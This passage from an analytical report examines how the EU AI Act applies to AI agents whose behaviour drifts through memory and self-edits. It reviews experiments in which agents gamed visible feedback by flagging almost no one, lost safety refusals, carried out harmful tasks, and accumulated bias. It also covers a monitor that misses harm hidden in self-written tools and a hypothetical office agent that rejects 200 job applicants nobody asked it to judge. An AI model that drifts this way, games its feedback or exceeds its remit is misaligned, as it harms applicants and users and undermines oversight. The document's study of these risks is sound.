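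The cost is considerable but not prohibitive. If the vendor has 300 customers and each customer's agent has its own memory, weekly updates produce 15,600 versions a year. Testing each version 20 times on 100 applications takes about 31 million evaluations. At one cent per evaluation, that is €312,000 a year, or roughly €1,000 per customer. The vendor could save money by not testing in weeks when few notes changed.

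Saving the state has other limits. To replay a case, the vendor also has to record what each tool returned, because it can't save the outside world. If it uses a model through an online service, the supplier may withdraw the old version. The search for an applicant's illness would not appear as a new version, because nothing in the saved state changed. The vendor has to examine logs of the agent's actions to find such behaviour.

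Data protection law makes it harder to keep an agent's memory. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. It requires providers and users of agents to separate memory by activity and user, limit how long they store it, and be able to erase personal data. Nannini and colleagues conclude that data protection law and the AI Act both point towards memory that is bounded, auditable and erasable. But an agent can no longer be replayed exactly once its notes are erased. A vendor could reduce this conflict by storing general lessons without names and keeping test results after deleting the notes behind them.

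### Whether agents with untraceable drift are unlawful

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently be placed on the EU market if its provider cannot trace its drift. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The provider has to show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
2. The assessment that shows this covers only a certain range of behaviour.
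3. If the provider can't detect when the agent leaves that range, it can't show that the agent still meets the requirements.

The argument is strongest on logging, because Article 12 requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, and a provider whose logs cannot reveal relevant drift does not meet that requirement. Article 15 also supports the argument, because the agent must remain appropriately accurate throughout its lifetime.

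However, "untraceable" is a matter of degree. No provider can explain every change in a complex system, and the Act requires appropriate accuracy and acceptable risks, not perfect knowledge. A provider can also limit the harm from drift it does not fully understand. Suppose the agent's memory affects only the wording of its emails, while a separate frozen model ranks the applicants. The agent's writing style may drift in ways nobody can trace, but the provider can still show that the rankings have not changed. The conclusion therefore seems right only for drift that could breach a requirement without the provider noticing.

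With that restriction, the conclusion would mainly prohibit certain designs, not agents as such. A vendor that cannot trace what its agent learns from stored memory can delete the memory after every session. Recruiters would then have to repeat their preferences, but the vendor could assess the agent much more easily. An agent without memory can still combine its tools in harmful ways, and Nannini and colleagues report that validated methods for evaluating systems of several agents hardly exist.

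Even if such an agent is unlawful, nobody may stop it from reaching the market, because recruitment falls under internal control.

Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the essential requirements were "already binding" and that their conclusion described the current legal position. This was wrong for agents on sale at the time, because even under the original timetable the rules for Annex III uses began only in August 2026. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the requirements more carefully as binding for systems that reach the market "after the applicable dates". They probably mean that the requirements are final law, whereas most of the technical standards are still drafts.

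The high-risk requirements have been postponed, so before 2 December 2027 they do not prevent a vendor from selling a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Data protection and non-discrimination law already apply, however. After that date, the vendor could rely on the same transitional rule as the supplier of the credit model that changes every day.

### High-risk uses that nobody chose

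A recruitment agent at least has an assessed purpose that it can depart from. Schnurr describes a harder case, in which a provider gives a general-purpose assistant the ability to plan and use outside tools. When a company connects such an agent to its internal systems, the agent may take part in a high-risk activity that nobody deployed it for.

Suppose a retailer's office manager tells a general agent to clear a shared mailbox that contains 300 job applications. The agent sorts them by how well they match the advertised jobs and sends rejections to the weakest 200. A tool built to do this would be high-risk, but the manager only meant to have the mailbox cleared.

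Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. Schnurr argues that this rule does not suit an agent well when its purpose in practice emerges from its own behaviour. The agent can't be the provider, because it is not a person or an organisation. The manager did not decide to use the agent for recruitment, and its original provider may have forbidden that use.

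The draft classification guidelines would solve part of this problem. If the provider advertised the agent for "any office task" and did not consistently exclude hiring, recruitment would be part of the agent's intended purpose, and the provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start. If the provider clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the draft gives no obvious answer. Providers must classify a system before they place it on the market, so the agent's later behaviour does not by itself change the classification.

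In that case, responsibility should probably depend on what the retailer knew. It is hard to call one unexpected afternoon of sorting applications a change of intended purpose. But if the manager notices this and lets the agent handle the mailbox every week, the retailer has effectively chosen to use it for recruitment. This rule would be fair to the retailer, but the high-risk requirements would not protect the 200 people the agent rejected on the first afternoon.

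The original provider could prevent much of this more cheaply than its customers could. For example, it could design the agent to stop and ask for instructions when it recognises a job application or a loan request. This check would sometimes fail, but it would support the provider's claim that the agent is not intended for high-risk uses.

The agent also has no assessed baseline. Schnurr notes that the rules on substantial modification compare a system with its assessed version, which a general-purpose system normally lacks. If the retailer becomes the provider, it has to carry out the first conformity assessment of an agent that it did not build and whose memory already contains months of office work. The retailer would do best to assess a separate copy that starts with an empty memory and only handles applications.

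The retailer may get little help from the original provider. Original providers have a duty to assist a new provider, and Legal 500 reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching it. But a provider that carefully excluded hiring could probably use the exception to that duty and would not have to help the retailer.

### The case for a flexible reading

A strict reading could make very many companies providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr gives the example of HR staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. University lecturers may use the same assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. If each of these uses changed the assistant's intended purpose, the employer and the university would both need a conformity assessment. Schnurr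 warns that such a low threshold could conflict with the Act's proportionate, risk-based approach.

Some of the examples are more convincing than others. Drafting exam questions has little influence on how a particular student is graded. But a CV summary can leave out the qualification that would have got the applicant an interview, and a systematic comparison of candidates is close to a ranking. A sensible threshold would depend on how much the output influences the decision about a person, which is also the test the draft guidelines use for linked systems.

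Flexibility is also useful when an agent learns. A recruiter may correct an agent that keeps confusing two professional qualifications. Under the risk-based reading of "affected", a saved note that only prevents this error is not a substantial modification.

The legislators also chose general definitions so that they would not have to rewrite the law for every new kind of software. Interpreting "change" to include an agent's accumulated memory is consistent with that choice, and so is interpreting it to exclude harmless drift. But providers would usually decide for themselves which drift is harmless, so excluding it is easier to defend if an authority can check their old versions and test results.

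How strict the rules should be could depend on what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues take this approach to human oversight. They would require that a person be able to intervene before an irreversible action if checking it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk. By the same logic, the vendor could let the agent freely remember recruiters' email preferences, but would test notes that influence rankings before the agent uses them. The vendor would not let the agent's memory weaken the rule that a person must approve rejections.

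For now, companies have to make most of these distinctions without official help. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the Commission's AI Office on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour during use. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, met on 16 November and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future work.

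## Experiments with agents that change after release

No published experiment seems to have tested a working agent in an Annex III use under a plan for pre-determined changes. The closest is a simulation of a lender's customer checks, which uses no language model. In other experiments, agents built on language models collected memories or wrote their own rules and tools, and many became less safe or less reliable, even when the model's weights stayed the same.

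### A credit pipeline with a frozen model

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes that agents in a credit pipeline should be able to change only their "harness", meaning the instructions, tool calls and individual checks around the model, while the model's weights stay frozen. An edit to the harness changes a text or a setting, so the provider can identify, test and undo it much more easily than an update to the weights.

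The simulation covers one check from such a pipeline. Each case has a name that matches some record, such as a formal designation, a negative press report or a political office, and a chain of companies through which the person owns something. At first the agent flags a case if the type of match counts and the person holds at least 25% of the first company in the chain. Then the supervisor reinterprets the rule in one of three ways:

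- The threshold rises to 30, 40 or 50%.
- Some types of match no longer count.
- The threshold applies to the effective stake. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20%, so the agent should no longer flag this person.

In all three cases the old agent flags too many people. Software then looks for a repair, and may add or remove a type of match or move the threshold by fixed steps. If this fails three times in a row for the same kind of error, the software may replace the ownership check with another from a fixed library.

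Every edit has to pass an admission test on stored cases, which carry labels under the new rule. Among the $n$ cases where the targeted kind of error is possible, let $b$ be the number of errors the edit corrects and $c$ the number it introduces. The improvement is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{b-c}{n},$$

and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero. In addition, the edit may spoil at most 0.5% of all the stored cases that the current version gets right.

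In one run, the software proposed an edit to ignore formal designations. The edit met the first condition because it would have removed 287 false alarms and added 4. But it would also have turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions into errors, so the test rejected it.

### What the admission test prevented

Akhtyamov simulated 90 runs of 23,000 synthetic cases each, with ten runs for every combination of three rule changes and three levels of severity. The baselines included an agent that never adapts, one that immediately receives a perfect update, and one that an engineer correctly repairs after 2,000 cases. Another version used the same software but accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases.

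Reviewers in the simulation check every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see nearly all of the false alarms and hardly any of the missed cases.

| How the software accepts edits | Proposed | Accepted | Accepted but harmful | Runs that ended with over 10% of cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |
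| Admission test with old labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

With a moderate cut in the types of match, the agent that relied on visible errors and the perfect update both had a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. But the agent missed 79.7% of the people it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% for the perfect update. It had reduced false alarms by flagging very few people. This is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) addresses, because the agent's decisions determined which errors anyone saw.

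The count of zero harmful edits in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov counted harmful edits on stored cases that the test had not used, but these cases came from the same period as the test cases and were labelled by the same rule. As Akhtyamov acknowledges, an edit that passes on one half of the stored cases will nearly always pass on the other.

The test also blocked good repairs. In the hardest version of the effective-stake problem, the agent recovered in only five of ten runs, and the test rejected exactly the right repair 24 times. The simulation randomly flips 2% of outcomes, and a repair that changes many decisions exposes enough of this noise to exceed the 0.5% limit. With a 1% limit, all ten runs recovered. A real provider that discovered this problem after selling the system could not simply loosen the limit, because the limit would be part of the plan it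 fixed at the initial assessment.

The comparison with the engineer depends on the assumed delay. At moderate severity, the adaptive agent made fewer extra errors than the engineer's version in all three families (82 against 295 for the threshold change). In the hardest structural case, it made more than the engineer's version (500 against 408).

### Whether this makes changes pre-determinable

Akhtyamov argues that changes are "pre-determinable" under Article 43(4) when the set of edits, the library and the admission rule are all fixed, because the provider can describe them in the technical documentation before sale.

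The argument holds for this simulation. Each of the five types of match can either count or not. If the threshold can take 20 values, from 5% to 100% in steps of five points, and the library holds two ownership checks, there are $2^5 \times 20 \times 2 = 1{,}280$ possible versions. A provider could test all of them before sale, which it could not do for a model that retrains its weights.

Performance is harder to determine in advance because the new rule does not exist at the initial assessment. Somebody has to write it later and relabel the stored cases. When Akhtyamov kept the old labels, the test rejected the correct repair 470 times because it counted as a mistake under the old rule. The provider's plan would therefore also have to specify who writes a new rule and who checks it. The software will adapt the agent to the new rule even if the rule is wrong.

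The admission test also compares each edit with the version in use rather than the version that was assessed, so small losses could again add up over several years. Each accepted edit can turn up to 0.5% of the decisions that are still correct into errors, although no run accepted more than four edits.

The argument does not yet extend to agents that write their own instructions. The software in the simulation chooses from a fixed list, but a language model can write any sentence, and nobody can list and test every sentence before sale. The provider could then predetermine only the procedure for making changes, which does not satisfy Article 43(4) without limits on performance. Akhtyamov says the next experiment is to have a language model propose the edits.

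Because the weights are frozen, a provider that relies on the exemption for harness edits also needs the behavioural reading of "learn".

### What an examiner would have to take on trust

The software records every accepted and rejected edit in a log before an edit goes live. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an examiner can detect deleted or reordered records. All 540 logs from the experiment passed this check. However, a provider that holds the only copy could rewrite the whole log and recalculate the fingerprints. To prevent this, the provider could regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider.

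Even an honest log would leave the examiner to trust several things:

- The rule behind the new labels is correct.
- The stored cases still resemble current customers.
- The supplier of the language model has not changed it. Akhtyamov states that the design offers no protection against this.
- The test measures everything that matters.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The data contain no protected characteristics, so an edit could harm one ethnic group without the log showing it. The admission test also does not check whether the agent should have made a decision. In a separate simulation, Akhtyamov tested cases in which a necessary source of evidence had not responded and the agent should have passed the case to a person. A pipeline that ignored missing sources decided 55.1% of these cases itself. Adding a checking step reduced this to 6.5%, but Akhtyamov had assumed, not measured,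 how often that step finds and corrects an error.

The simulated task, checking names and company ownership, also differs from the use covered by Annex III, which is assessing people's creditworthiness. Such a check might still be part of a high-risk system if it materially influenced who gets a loan.

### Admission tests with real language models

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let language models write their own rules in free text. After an agent did badly, it proposed a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. Separate software then replayed up to three earlier failures and two earlier sessions in which something had worked. The software kept the rule if at least one failure improved and no measured score fell by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

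The experiment used four models for office applications, command-line work and customer service. In each of 16 pairs of runs, one run used this software and the other did not, and the agents attempted each task four times. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and kept 1,244.

Of the 383 rules that the software rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A provider that checks only whether a rule fixes the original failure would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful rules is probably higher, because replaying two old sessions can reveal only a few side effects. Replay was impossible for the command-line tasks, so the software used a weaker test of later performance there and rejected no rules.

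Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the office tasks, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last, while the agent's advantage over the unchanged version fell from 0.017 to −0.016. A further check replayed stored cases with all the rules active, but it was designed to detect a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could not detect a small decline across many tasks. Only one of the five configurations with such data showed a statistically clear decline, so the result could be chance. Still, the decline resembles the problem of many small updates that each stay within their limit.

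The agents with this software had higher average scores in all 16 pairs, but only two differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted every rule, so their results do not isolate the benefit of the admission test. Akhtyamov made that comparison, but without a language model.

Repeated testing also gives bad changes more chances to pass. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes spreading one overall error allowance across all changes and issuing a certificate for each decision. This is attractive for a provider's plan because the provider could state before sale the highest probability it accepts of approving at least one bad change. But the mathematical guarantees assume that the data do not depend on the agent. Sengupta describes their validity when the agent produces its own data as an open conjecture.

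The live experiment does little to answer that question. In single runs, agents repaired up to five more of 52 software bugs, but Sengupta left out the test for harness edits because it took too long.

### Agents that became less safe through ordinary use

Four other experiments put no legal or statistical limit on the agent's changes and measured what happened.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to agents' weights, memory, tools and workflows. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filled agents' memories with harmless tasks and then gave the agents dangerous ones. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could edit their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical assistants that could not. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates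 in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with memory become more prejudiced.

| Experiment | Models and task | Amount of testing | Change | Did a fixed test set detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding | Qwen3-Coder-480B repairs software | Three rounds of learning | Refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Qwen2.5-72B handles refunds | 100 simulated rounds | Stable at first, then a sudden collapse at round 60 | Yes, but with only 10 queries |
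| Zhao and colleagues | Seven models, web and household tasks | One reported result per model on each of three benchmarks | GPT-4o carried out 50% of harmful browser tasks, up from 37% | Yes, in all 21 comparisons |
| Das and colleagues | Three models, personal assistant | 3,435 attempts by each version | Failed 32.2% of safety tests, against 24.3% for unchanged agents | No fixed set, because software rewrote the tests during the search |
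| Ma and colleagues | Six models with three kinds of memory, scoring people | 100 turns, with 3,776 scenarios every 20 turns | Bias grew and spread to unrelated groups | Yes |

Memory can greatly change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. If only changes to weights counted as learning, neither the exemption nor the feedback-loop duty would apply to most of these agents.

Zhao and colleagues have the best explanation, which is that memories of completed tasks show an agent how to act but rarely when to stop. To check that longer prompts were not the cause, they replaced GPT-4o's memories with equally long instructions. It carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with its memories and 38% with the instructions, close to the original 37%. Memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse more harmless tasks. A hiring agent might similarly become so cautious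 that it passes nearly every application to a recruiter.

Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate.

The headline result of Das and colleagues needs the most caution because the researchers selected safety tests that the unchanged agents passed. On those tests, agents that had changed failed 316 of 720, while unchanged agents failed none. The table therefore uses all the tests they tried, on which the changed agents' failure rate was about eight percentage points higher. The difference may be smaller in ordinary use, because the software was searching for tasks that only the changed agent would fail.

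Das and colleagues also trained a monitor to read one model's written reasoning and block harmful answers. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked worst for agents that had edited their tools, stopping only 54.8% of their harmful answers, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool. For example, one agent had written a tool that removed sensitive details only on request. A provider should therefore test the tools as well as read the agent's reasoning.

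The experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closest to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Their agents scored invented people for pay, credit and cultural fit, using descriptions that differed only in one characteristic, such as race or age. During these tests the agents could read their memory but not add to it, so the testing did not change them. A provider of hiring systems could copy this design almost directly. However, the researchers put prejudiced remarks into the users' messages, so the results do not show how fast bias would grow with ordinary recruiters. Labelling each exchange for fairness before storing it reduced the growth of bias by more than half.

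The speed of decline also varies. Shao and colleagues saw a gradual loss of safety when models retrained their own weights, but the customer service agent changed abruptly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the hypothetical example of a 1% loss per generation, which would leave $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of the original safety after 50 generations. A provider that tests once a quarter might detect a slow decline in time but would react far too late to a sudden one.

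### Rath's Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a single index to detect drift in teams of agents. The index combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 25% | Choice, order and settings of tools |
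| Coordination | 25% | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 20% | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human interventions |

If $C$, $T$, $I$ and $B$ are the averages of the four groups, the index is

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B.$$

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. An alarm follows if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

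Averaging can hide serious failures. The measure of human interventions makes up less than 7% of the index, so if it fell from 1 to 0 in an otherwise perfect system, the index would still be 0.93. Even two measures at zero would not trigger the alarm. The index also rewards stability whether or not the behavior is correct, so an agent that consistently ranks older applicants too low can get a perfect score and then lose points when it is corrected.

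All the results come from 847 simulated workflows in office automation, finance and compliance. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Teams that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The paper's methods section describes simulated workflows and simulated time, although its limitations section mentions financial-services data and observation windows of up to 18 months, which sound like real use.

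Some of the findings also follow from how the index is calculated. Rath reports that systems with a low index need more human interventions and have more conflicts between agents, but the index already includes human interventions and agreement between agents. The numbers therefore do not establish how often or how quickly deployed agents drift. The twelve measures are still useful to log if the provider looks at each one separately and adds results for different groups of people.

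### What a convincing test would look like

Akhtyamov, Sengupta, and Tayebati and colleagues limit the procedure by which an agent may change, and Akhtyamov also limits which versions it can reach. The other experiments measure only outcomes. None of the experiments combines a real language model, a decision about people, and limits set in advance.

Most of the tasks are also easier to judge than Annex III decisions. An agent that writes harmful code has clearly failed, whereas a hiring agent may do harm by ranking one group slightly worse. The fixed test sets worked because the researchers knew which harm to look for.

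For a recruitment agent, a convincing test could work as follows:

1. The vendor gives an outside laboratory the assessed agent and its plan. The plan names the parts that may change, the admission test, the limits for each group of applicants and the actions that always need approval.
2. The laboratory simulates a year of use with 60 employers, some of whose recruiters mark down older applicants. The agent gets feedback only on people who were interviewed.
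3. For each employer, the laboratory runs one agent that never changes, one that changes freely and one that follows the plan.
4. Every month, it compares each agent with the assessed version on applications the vendor has never seen. It also checks the agent's emails and other actions.
5. It secretly adds some harmful changes, such as a misleading note in memory or a different underlying model, and records how long the vendor takes to find them.

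The experiment needs the agents that change freely because, if they also stay within the limits, the test was too easy to show whether the plan works. The number of employers also matters. Even if none of the 60 agents under the plan broke a limit, the true share that would break one could still be about 5%.

Simulated recruiters may be more predictable than real ones, so the laboratory should also try the agent at a few companies. It could begin by hiding the agent's rankings from recruiters, which protects applicants but also prevents the agent from influencing its own feedback. To study that influence, the laboratory has to let the agent affect some real applications, and the vendor must then obtain the applicants' informed consent and provide the other safeguards in Article 60.
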